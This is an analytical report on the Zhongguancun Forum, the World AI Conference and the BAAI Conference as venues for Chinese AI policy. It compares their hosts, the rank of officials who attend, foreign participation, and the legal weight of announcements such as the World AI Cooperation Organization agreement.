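# The Zhongguancun Forum, the World AI Conference and the BAAI Conference as venues for Chinese AI policy

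## Who hosts the three conferences and who attends them

The Chinese government announces and debates much of its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) at annual conferences. Three of the best known are the Zhongguancun Forum (ZGC Forum) in Beijing, a general science and technology forum with some AI sessions; the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, which combines an AI trade fair with a diplomatic meeting; and the BAAI Conference, the annual research meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Outside observers treat the speeches, documents and even guest lists at these events as policy signals, meaning evidence of what the government intends, whether or not the statements made there are binding. How useful these signals are depends a good deal on who runs the event and who attends.

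### What kind of event each one is

The ZGC Forum, which started in 2007, is the oldest of the three conferences. The Beijing Municipal Government's *About ZGC Forum* lists an edition for every year since then except 2015, 2016 and 2022. The forum took place in September in 2021, May in 2023, April in 2024 and late March in 2025 and 2026. It is named after Zhongguancun, a part of northwest Beijing that was an obscure village before 1949 and became China's first national high-tech zone in 1988, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for openness, cooperation in science & technology at ZGC Forum* (2021).

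AI is a small part of the Zhongguancun Forum's wide programme. The 2026 forum ran for five days and had more than 100 activities (Yuan, *ZGC Forum Annual Conference opens*, 2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the forum's focus as 6G, brain-computer interfaces and cell and gene therapies. AI had a theme day on 27 March, with a core forum and six parallel sessions (Beijing Municipal Government, *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference*, 2026). The forum also includes a technology trade fair, a start-up competition and a slot for releasing research results and policies.

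WAIC covers only AI. It began in 2018 and is now held in July. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces it to the 2017 national AI development plan, which aimed to make China the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030. Shanghai's action plan for 2019 to 2021 assigned the conference to gather innovation resources from around the world. The exhibition has grown from 324 companies on 40,000 square metres (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2021) to 1,117 companies on more than 100,000 square metres in 2026, when the conference also included 158 forums (China Daily, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026).

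The World AI Conference added its diplomatic half later, as the formula for its programme shows. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) summarised the programme as "1+1+2+10+N", where the first two figures stood for an opening and a closing ceremony. The city used the same formula in 2025, but the second "1" now stood for the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, a gathering of government representatives that was part of the event's official name by 2024.

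The BAAI Conference has the narrowest programme. Its first edition, in 2019, drew 1,500 people, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). The eighth ran for two days in June 2026, with 25 thematic seminars and about 200 presentations and dialogues within them. Liu Sitong's *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) lists subjects such as AI agents, AI self-evolution and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave).

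### Ministries, cities and one institute

Seven central bodies and one city organise the ZGC Forum. Huairou Science City's *2026 Zhongguancun Forum Exhibition* (2026) gives the list for that year's exhibition:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the commission that supervises companies owned by the central government
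- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the China Association for Science and Technology, an official umbrella body for scientific societies
- the Beijing municipal government

Xinhua's *习近平向2023中关村论坛致贺信* (2023) lists the same eight hosts for the forum itself. In 2021 the forum had only four: the science ministry, the Academy of Sciences, the Association and Beijing. The economic agencies joined between 2021 and 2023, which fits the forum's 2026 theme of merging technological and industrial innovation.

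Accounts of WAIC's hosts differ, largely because the list keeps changing. The Chinese Academy of Engineering was a co-host from 2021 to 2023 but is not on the official lists for 2024 and 2025. In Thome's account of the first edition, Shanghai officials mention the State Council, China's cabinet, among the bodies that co-hosted and approved it. The recent lists include ministries and agencies under the State Council, but not the State Council itself. The fullest official list, in the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025), consists of nine central bodies and the Shanghai municipal government.

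Six of those nine also organise the ZGC Forum. The other three are the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Ministry of Education and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Foreign Ministry, which would have to negotiate an international AI agreement, is listed first among WAIC's hosts in both 2024 and 2025 but is only a guest at the ZGC Forum. The supervisor of central state-owned companies joined WAIC's hosts in 2025, when more than 30 such companies were due to exhibit.

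The central ministries named as hosts do not necessarily do most of the work. At the 2025 press briefing, a Shanghai official presented the preparations, and officials from the Foreign Ministry, the planning commission and the industry ministry helped answer questions.

BAAI is the sole host of the BAAI Conference. It describes itself as a non-profit research institute whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. It is not a private foundation, since the city's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian, the district around Zhongguancun, launched it in November 2018, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. ChinAI's dispatch adds that the science ministry supported the project and that BAAI's task was to carry out a Beijing city plan for AI. The South China Morning Post also names the municipality and the science ministry as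 its backers. The science minister and Beijing's then mayor, Chen Jining, attended the founding ceremony, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations on it. The institute condemned the decision, Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*.

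### What the rank of the opening speaker measures

Chinese politics has a fairly explicit order of rank, and Communist Party posts count for more than state ones. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and the country's president, ranks highest and leads the Politburo Standing Committee, which has seven members, including the premier. The wider Politburo ranks next, with about two dozen members, normally including the Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai. Ministers and mayors rank lower, and a mayor is deputy to the city's Party secretary. State titles alone can be a misleading guide to rank. Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing are both vice premiers, but only Ding sits on the Standing Committee.

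Leaders such as vice premiers have little time and can decline invitations, so their attendance is a rough measure of a conference's political backing. Chinese officials also treat a leader's involvement as a sign of support. When Xi sent a letter to the ZGC Forum in 2023, Ding told the audience that it reflected the great importance Xi attached to science and international cooperation, China Daily (2023) reported. A letter or video takes less of a leader's time than attending in person, so it should count as weaker evidence of backing.

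The table lists the most senior confirmed Chinese speakers at each opening and, where relevant, the Party body they sat on at the time.

| Year | ZGC Forum | WAIC | BAAI Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 September: Xi Jinping by video; Vice Premier Liu He (Politburo) declared it open | 8 July: Li Qiang, then Shanghai Party secretary (Politburo) | Unconfirmed |
| 2022 | No edition on the official list | 1 September: Gong Zheng, mayor of Shanghai; head of the industry ministry by video | Unconfirmed (online, from 31 May) |
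| 2023 | 25 May: letter from Xi; Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang (Standing Committee) | 6 July: Chen Jining, Shanghai Party secretary (Politburo) | Unconfirmed |
| 2024 | 25 April: Ding Xuexiang (Standing Committee) | 4 July: Premier Li Qiang (Standing Committee) | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | 27 March: Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing (Politburo) | 26 July: Premier Li Qiang (Standing Committee) | 6 June: Yin Yong, mayor of Beijing |
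| 2026 | 25 March: Ding Xuexiang (Standing Committee) | 17 July: Xi Jinping in person | 12 June: Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, presided |

Up to 2023, the ZGC Forum drew more senior officials than WAIC. Xi appeared by video in 2021 and a vice premier attended in person, as 科技导报's *2021中关村论坛在北京举行* (2021) records. WAIC's leading officials in those years came from Shanghai and the industry ministry. Shanghai Daily's *The growing influence of AI stressed at WAIC opening* (2021) quotes the city's Party secretary, its mayor and the industry minister. In 2022 the mayor spoke at the ceremony, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *World Artificial Intelligence Congress opens in Shanghai* (2022), and the minister appeared by video, according to China Daily's *Major AI conference kicks off in Shanghai* (2022). Chen Jining spoke in 2023 as Shanghai's Party secretary, according to the State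 Council's *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs in artificial intelligence*. He had earlier witnessed BAAI's founding as mayor of Beijing.

Xi wrote to WAIC for its first edition in 2018, calling AI an opportunity that also raised new problems of law, security, employment and ethics. He sent messages to the ZGC Forum more often, in 2019, 2021 and 2023 (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The two-year pattern did not continue in 2025. At that year's opening, Yin Li, Beijing's Party secretary, still spoke of three messages, according to Beijing Daily's *Zhang Guoqing Attends and Opens the 2025 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2025).

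By then the order had reversed. Li Qiang, now premier, opened WAIC in 2024 and gave the keynote again in 2025, as China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reported. His visits are slightly ambiguous evidence, since he had opened the 2021 edition as Shanghai's Party chief and may simply have kept an attachment to it. Xi's appearance in 2026 is stronger evidence of the reversal. It was his first at WAIC, according to Thome, and the Foreign Ministry announced it four days ahead in *Xi Jinping to Attend and Address the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Protocol may still partly explain it, since foreign heads of state and government also came, and a visiting president expects a host of equal rank.

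A Standing Committee member's speech at the ZGC Forum is weak evidence about AI in particular, which is another reason for care with the table. The speaker's rank shows backing for the event as a whole, and the forum covers science and technology at large. Ding's 2026 address, which Beijing Daily's *Ding Xuexiang and Yin Li Address the Opening Ceremony* (2026) summarises, was mostly about regional innovation centres and research cooperation.

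The BAAI Conference draws much lower-ranking officials than the other two. Its highest-ranking confirmed speaker is Yin Yong, the mayor of Beijing. Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) reports his appearance. The institute's own release on the 2026 conference, carried by Barchart (2026), mentions no government speaker. Hosts rarely leave out a speaker of a mayor's rank, so probably no official that senior spoke.

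### The domestic audience and how the hosts count it

Officials are most prominent at the ZGC Forum. Attendees at the 2026 opening included the science minister, the head of the state-assets commission, a vice minister of foreign affairs, the presidents of both national academies and Beijing's city leaders. Companies and investors come to make deals, with more than 20 matchmaking events and over 500 projects on show.

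WAIC has a more commercial crowd. In 2026 it drew 177 procurement delegations, and China Daily put their intended purchases at 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion). About 180 start-ups pitched for funding. More than 100 of the exhibitors came from Beijing despite its rivalry with Shanghai, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Hardcore Innovation Power Shines on Global AI Stage* (2026). WAIC also caters to the general public, with hands-on displays of humanoid robots and self-driving cars. The BAAI Conference centres on academics. In 2026 it drew more than 200 scholars, along with over 40 company founders, chief executives and chief scientists, and a group of scientists under 30.

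The attendance figures come from the hosts, who count different things. The usual figure for the ZGC Forum is 1,000. CGTN gives "more than 1,000" guests for the whole 2026 event, while Beijing Daily gives about 1,000 for the opening ceremony alone. The figure was about the same in 2021, when the programme had 60 activities instead of 100. It looks like the number of people invited, and total attendance over the five days must be larger.

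WAIC counted over 400,000 on-site visitors in 2026, up from 140,000 in 2021. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) also reports 1,568 Chinese and foreign experts, the closest equivalent to the ZGC Forum's thousand guests. BAAI claims a record of more than 10,000 on-site participants in 2026. Eight editions at that level would total only about 80,000, so most of the 600,000 registered participants Liu Sitong reports since 2019 must not have attended in person.

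Online totals deserve even less trust. BAAI reports over 5 million viewers for 2026 and WAIC more than 3 billion views, which would be over a third of the world's population if each view were a different person. WAIC's numbers also don't fit together well. The city credits the first seven editions with more than 2.5 billion online participants. Thome, citing the conference, puts the audience at 253 million in 2020 and over 2 billion by 2024. If the 2024 figure covers only that year, those two editions and the 383 million of 2021 already exceed 2.5 billion without the other four editions.

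### How far the two Beijing events overlap

The ZGC Forum and the BAAI Conference share venues. The Zhongguancun International Innovation Center was the forum's main venue in March 2026 and hosted the BAAI Conference that June. In 2025 the BAAI Conference opened in the Zhongguancun exhibition centre, home of the forum's permanent exhibition, which Zhang Guoqing had toured that March.

The BAAI Conference was formally linked to the Zhongguancun Forum for one year. The Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022) describes the online conference as part of the 2022 Zhongguancun Forum. But the city's list has no 2022 forum, and Guo and colleagues' count of 14 editions before 2024 also leaves that year out. Presumably the main forum was not held, but some of its associated events were.

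The institutions behind the Zhongguancun Forum and the BAAI Conference also overlap. The Beijing municipal government co-organises the forum, and its science commission helped to found BAAI. The science ministry supports both. The programme for the forum's 2026 AI day includes a demonstration of BAAI's open-source work, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *AI Day to open Friday at Zhongguancun Forum with global scientists, entrepreneurs* (2026). Because much the same city authorities back both events, an observer who hears the same message at each should not count it as two independent signals.

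## Who comes from abroad, and in what role

Foreign attendance is harder to compare than the rank of the Chinese speakers, because the usual measure is a count of countries, which is the same whether a country sends its president or a single professor. For 2026, WAIC's hosts reported 102 countries and international organisations, and the ZGC Forum's hosts reported more than 100 countries and regions. The BAAI Conference has drawn people from more than 30 countries since 2019, according to Liu Sitong. By this measure, the two larger events look similar and the BAAI Conference looks less international.

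What foreign guests can do depends on their role. Government representatives can sign international agreements. The head of an international organisation can't bind its member states, but can offer programmes and give an event some standing. Executives can make deals for their companies. Scientists can exchange findings and issue joint statements, as Chinese and Western researchers did in London in 2026 (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)).

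The table sorts the confirmed foreign guests of 2026 by role.

| Role | WAIC | ZGC Forum | BAAI Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of state or government | Leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Other government representatives | A Russian presidential aide, a Pakistani minister of state and others | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| International officials | UN Secretary-General; a deputy head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | Head of the International Organization for Standardization; a deputy head of the World Intellectual Property Organization | None confirmed |
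| Executives | Heads of a US cooling-technology start-up and Uzbekistan's IT park | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton, Gilles Brassard, John Hopcroft, Omar Yaghi | Academics from Finland, Germany and Britain | Whitfield Diffie; Andrew Barto by video; Bo An of Singapore |

### Heads of government and diplomats in Shanghai

WAIC's diplomatic side grew quickly between 2025 and 2026. The foreign speakers at the 2025 opening included Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. City News Service's *WAIC 2025 opens in Shanghai with global calls for AI governance* (2025) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent a video. China Daily counted 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions, while the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) gave a total of over 40 countries and international organisations.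 The two counts may well be consistent, since only the second includes organisations.

A year later three national leaders spoke at the opening: President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia and Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand. Guterres came in person. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists all four, and the German broadcaster DW also reported that Hun Manet, Anutin and Guterres were attending. Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, an aide to its president, according to Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Opens in Shanghai* (2026). (The same page mistakenly gives Cambodia's prime minister as Hun Sen, who is Hun Manet's father and predecessor.)

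Representatives of around 80 countries and international organisations attended the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance in 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). The meeting's exact growth is unclear because the ministry's 2025 account, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, gives no number, and the figures of 30 and 40 for 2025 describe the opening ceremony. Still, differences in counting would not easily explain a rise from about 40 to about 80.

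The total of 102 is a weaker measure of diplomatic turnout. The Shanghai Municipal Government describes it as a count of official representatives. But in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the text that China issued at the end, the phrase "more than 100 countries and international organizations" also covers business leaders, scholars and researchers, so some countries may have had no official there.

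Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) summarises what the visiting leaders offered and asked for. Tokayev offered to host a Central Asian office of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that 29 countries had just agreed to found. Hun Manet asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Anutin wanted AI to help fight online fraud and human trafficking, and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders.

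Countries could attend without choosing China's side, and it makes sense for a middle-sized country to take what both powers offer. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July, a few weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

Guterres also used his speech to seek support for two UN projects, a network of centres that train people in AI and a planned Global Fund for AI, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). More than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated centres for the network. China benefited from his presence too. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), the foreign minister thanks him for coming to witness the WAICO signing, although WAICO is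 not a UN body.

Chinese summaries don't reliably show what such guests endorsed. The Foreign Ministry reported that the four foreign speakers echoed the initiatives Xi had proposed. Guterres agreed with Xi on helping developing countries, but the ministry's summary omits his call to protect human rights and his request that the big AI companies disclose their environmental footprint.

### Fewer prominent Americans

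The main argument that American participation at WAIC has declined comes from Thome, who wrote in August 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute that follows Chinese politics. Thome names four earlier speakers or attendees: former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, who debated Alibaba's founder Jack Ma at the 2019 conference. None of them took part in 2026.

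Some of those absences mean little. Kissinger died in 2023. Hinton, a British-Canadian scientist, joined a science session at the 2025 conference, and Schmidt also attended that year. The absence of a few famous people in one year could be chance.

Sponsorship is better evidence because the records go back further. Qualcomm was the only American sponsor in 2023, and the number of American sponsors had been falling since 2019, according to Qu's *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week*. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla still took part that year, but OpenAI did not. So American companies had begun to lower their profile at WAIC well before Xi used it to present China as a leader in AI governance.

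The 2026 speaker lists show that Western scientists kept coming:

- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), gave a keynote.
- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, presented the UN's framework for AI governance.
- Gilles Brassard, who won the 2025 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry, discussed AI in science.
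- John Hopcroft, another Turing laureate, spoke about university education.

Yicai Global's *WAIC Highlights Part Two* reports the first four, and Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026) reports the last. The total number of laureates barely changed, from 12 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, though both figures may include Chinese winners.

These names are only partial evidence against Thome's point, which was about Americans. Sutton, Bengio and Brassard are all based in Canada, and Bengio was also co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Only Hopcroft and Yaghi made their careers at American universities. The organisers counted 432 foreign speakers, more than a quarter of all the experts in their count, but gave no breakdown by nationality, so the figure doesn't show how many were American. Thome's finding therefore holds for well-known American executives and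 former officials, but it would be wrong to extend it to Western scientists.

Some American companies still take part. China Daily (2025) named Amazon and Google among the companies due to show their work in 2025. At the 2026 conference, Global Times interviewed Seshu Madhavapeddy for *Foreign officials, CEOs see AI opportunities with China at WAIC* (2026). He heads Frore Systems, a Silicon Valley start-up that makes cooling technology and works with Lenovo, Tencent and Alibaba. Companies like his come because they have customers in China, where the leading American AI laboratories have much less to sell.

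Politics may not be the whole reason the laboratories' leaders stay away. Capelouto (2026) noted in *Token diplomacy* that they also missed the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. But executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had attended the G7 summit in France a month earlier, according to Tanner and colleagues.

Several American policy analysts were in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in 2026. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society spoke on a panel about international cooperation, and his colleague Alvin Wang Graylin talked with Chinese companies and people close to the regulators. Graylin reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that the most frequent Chinese request was for Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America went to smaller sessions on governing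 AI agents, which she describes in DigiChina's *Forum*.

Analysts can take messages like these home, but they can't negotiate. Graylin's Chinese contacts seem to have wanted someone who could. Several remarked that AI diplomacy has no one like Kissinger, who had standing in both countries.

Foreign researchers can now also come to WAIC for WAIC Academic, a conference for research papers chaired by the Chinese Turing laureate Andrew Yao. It took place on 18 July 2026 and attracted researchers from the United States, Japan, Singapore and France. It accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026). The conference is still small compared with the trade fair, but it gives scientists a reason to attend that is unrelated to diplomacy.

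### The ZGC Forum's hundred countries

The ZGC Forum's figure of participants from more than 100 countries and regions began as a forecast. Lin Xin, a vice-minister of science, gave it to reporters before the 2026 event, according to *China, ASEAN eye deeper innovation cooperation* (Zhang, 2026). The day after the opening, *China promotes open science cooperation* (Cheng and Yang, 2026) reported it as fact. The forecast may have been right, or it may have been repeated without a new count.

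Even if the number of countries is correct, the forum's thousand or so guests would average only ten per country, and fewer without the many Chinese guests. Beijing also has well over 100 foreign embassies, so the hosts could cover most of the countries by inviting diplomats who already live in the city. Neither report breaks the guests down by country or role.

The most senior foreign guests confirmed by name came from technical bodies. One was Sergio Mujica, secretary-general of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's standards are voluntary, but companies often follow them and governments sometimes write them into law, so ISO is useful to a country that wants its technology adopted abroad. However, Mujica's reported remarks were a general call for collaboration across sectors, and he can't adopt a standard alone because ISO's members, which are national standards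 bodies, vote on it.

Wang Binying, a deputy head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, told the forum that China accounts for more than 40 per cent of the world's patent filings in generative AI. Her statement gave the hosts useful publicity but did not commit her organisation to anything.

The foreign academics came from many fields. Peter Lund, a member of two Nordic academies, discussed AI in energy research, and Song Wenhui of University College London presented a hearing system. Omer Sahin Ganiyusufoglu of Germany's engineering academy spoke about working with universities and companies in Beijing. In the days before the forum, the president of the University of Manchester signed agreements with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Such partnerships suit a general science forum and offer little evidence about AI policy.

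The organisers of the session on cooperation with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) tied it to a five-year action plan between China and ASEAN, but the results Zhang reports were commercial. Two Chinese bodies, a centre under the country's planning commission and the Beijing company Zhongguancun Development Group, signed an agreement to help businesses expand abroad and attract foreign resources. The session also launched a service hub for AI companies, with CGS International Securities providing investment banking, and a financial scheme under the name of the Singaporean bank UOB for Zhongguancun firms entering Southeast Asia.

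Zhang mentions no ASEAN government as a party to any of this, so the session doesn't show that governments in Southeast Asia have agreed to anything. It is good evidence that Beijing wants its technology companies to sell there.

### Scientists and laboratory leaders at the BAAI Conference

The BAAI Conference's best-known foreign speaker is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He spoke by video link in June 2023, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) reported. BAAI's press release, Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026), lists him among past keynote speakers without giving the date or mentioning the video link, so a reader could easily assume that he had travelled to Beijing, perhaps recently.

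The 2023 edition drew unusually many people from Western laboratories. About a dozen prominent Americans and Britons took part, including Hinton and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) also lists researchers from DeepMind, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and reports that a deputy science minister spoke at the opening. Some participants joined online, so the list shows that they were willing to talk to a Chinese audience, but not necessarily to travel.

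In 2026 the two main foreign speakers were Turing Award winners. Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, came to Beijing and spoke on stage with a BAAI security researcher. Andrew Barto, who developed reinforcement learning with Sutton, spoke by video. Both are American, but neither runs an AI laboratory. Bo An, a dean at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, joined a panel on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

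BAAI's 2026 release lists nobody from an American AI laboratory, and there is no confirmed case from 2025 either. Junior researchers may have attended without publicity. A senior researcher probably did not, because BAAI still mentions Altman three years later and would be unlikely to leave out a more recent senior guest.

BAAI's place on the US Entity List may be part of the reason. The listing does not bar anyone from speaking at the institute's conference, but sharing controlled technology can count as an export, so a company's lawyers would have good reason to worry about a technical talk. An academic presenting published work has much less reason to worry.

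## What is announced at each conference and what force it has

The announcements at the three conferences range from an international treaty to a new version of a piece of software. Official summaries make them hard to tell apart, because they use words like "initiative" and "action plan" for documents of very different weight. Four questions help to sort them:

- **Who issued it?** A ministry has powers and can be held to its own document. A conference has neither powers nor staff once it closes.
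- **Whom does it bind?** A treaty binds states and a regulation binds companies, but most conference texts bind nobody.
- **What money or body stands behind it?** Somebody has to pay for a promise and carry it out.
- **What followed?** The answer can take years, but it is the best evidence of the four.

Non-binding texts can still influence people. Samm Sacks writes in DigiChina that officials at WAIC choose their words carefully on stage, and that companies interpret those words as guidance and may profit from following it. This influence is hard to measure.

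### Texts in WAIC's own name

WAIC has produced a diplomatic text every year since 2024. The 2024 text was the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, announced at the opening, according to Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Thome writes that "signatories" agreed to its five aims, which include promoting AI development and improving public understanding, but does not name any signatories. The declaration is not a treaty and creates no legal duties, but it shows the government's position, since Thome cites the Foreign Ministry as its source.

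The 2025 text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, has 13 points. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists it among five launches at the opening ceremony. It is more specific than the declaration and proposes joint research platforms and closer alignment of national rules. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that it was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no government body was publicly responsible for carrying it out. China's mission to the UN published the plan, so Chinese diplomats support it abroad, though that does not instruct any ministry to implement it.

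Among other things, the plan called for the early launch of two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly settled the terms of both a month later, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. Little of this can be credited to the plan, because both mechanisms were UN proposals already well under way when China backed them.

In 2026 the text was a Chair's Statement, which the chair can issue without anyone else's agreement. Diplomats use this format when the host wants a document but doesn't want to negotiate one. Most of the 15 points in Jiemian's copy begin with "we should". Several concern trade, including a suggestion that countries consider international economic rules for AI and recognise each other's standards.

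The chair's statement describes in the past tense what the conference "recognized" and "stressed" over four days, but MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) is time-stamped 06:16 GMT on 17 July, early afternoon in Shanghai on the first day. Chinese officials must have written the statement beforehand, with little input from the guests. It is therefore good evidence of what China wanted the conference to conclude, but almost no evidence of what the other hundred or so countries and organisations think.

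### Agency plans and Xi's pledges in 2026

Two documents from the 2026 conference have a clearer origin. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released an initiative on the global governance of AI agents, which has a section on respecting different models of governance. The National Development and Reform Commission released an AI Development Cooperation Action Plan. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina quotes the plan's promise of "global public scientific goods to the Global South" (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

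Both texts are stronger than the 2025 Action Plan because each is tied to a named agency, but neither is binding. The cyberspace administration can write rules for companies in China, but it has no authority over the foreign governments to which an initiative on global governance is addressed. The commission's plan seems more likely to lead to projects, because economic planning and investment are its normal work.

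Xi's own pledges are the easiest to check. Over the next five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China will:

- offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes
- develop AI application centres with six groupings: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS
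- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system

The ministry's account gives no budget and names no agency. Still, Chinese officials have strong reasons to meet a target that the Party's general secretary has announced in public. The pledge of 5,000 places over five years is also modest. It comes to 1,000 a year, or fewer than ten for each country if more than 100 developing countries share them equally, and a place may mean a short seminar. The MAZU pledge extends a system that China introduced at WAIC in 2025.

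### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO has progressed further than any other WAIC announcement, although it began as one of the vaguest. When Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, official media reported three broad goals and a "tentative" headquarters in Shanghai, but no timetable. Concordia AI reasonably judged that there was too little detail to assess the proposal. Xi repeated it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea.

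On 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

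SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37 members. Thailand is not among them, although its prime minister spoke at the WAIC opening the day after the ceremony.

China calls all the signatories "founding members", which makes WAICO sound more complete than it is. A government that signs a treaty of this kind shows that it intends to join, but the state is committed only when it ratifies. The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as recorded in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The spokesman still spoke of preparing the organisation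 and getting it into operation.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that the WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. By early December 2026 there was no confirmed second ratification, so WAICO probably did not legally exist yet, though it had a signed charter and a host city.

Three is a very low threshold for a body with global ambitions. It lets WAICO start early, but a handful of members could then take the first decisions. WAICO's Council, in which every member has a seat, decides by consensus where it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to be there, and 18 could carry a vote if nobody abstained. With only three members, China and one other could decide everything. (Magliveras calculates that a single vote would do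 in that case, which is true only if the second member abstains.)

The agreement also provides for a secretariat and funding. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies, individuals and other organisations can also contribute if the Council approves. WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI technology with countries that supply it, train people, encourage open-source projects and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. Its work covers only civilian AI. None of these functions obliges a member to change its AI laws, although Magliveras thinks the organisation could one day produce binding principles.

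Observers disagree about whether WAICO competes with the UN's work on AI or supports it. Graylin and colleagues set out both readings. In the competitive reading, China built a parallel institution to set standards and make developing countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China takes a similar view in DigiChina, calling WAICO a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI products. But she also notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations have not been very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of members before believing in this one.

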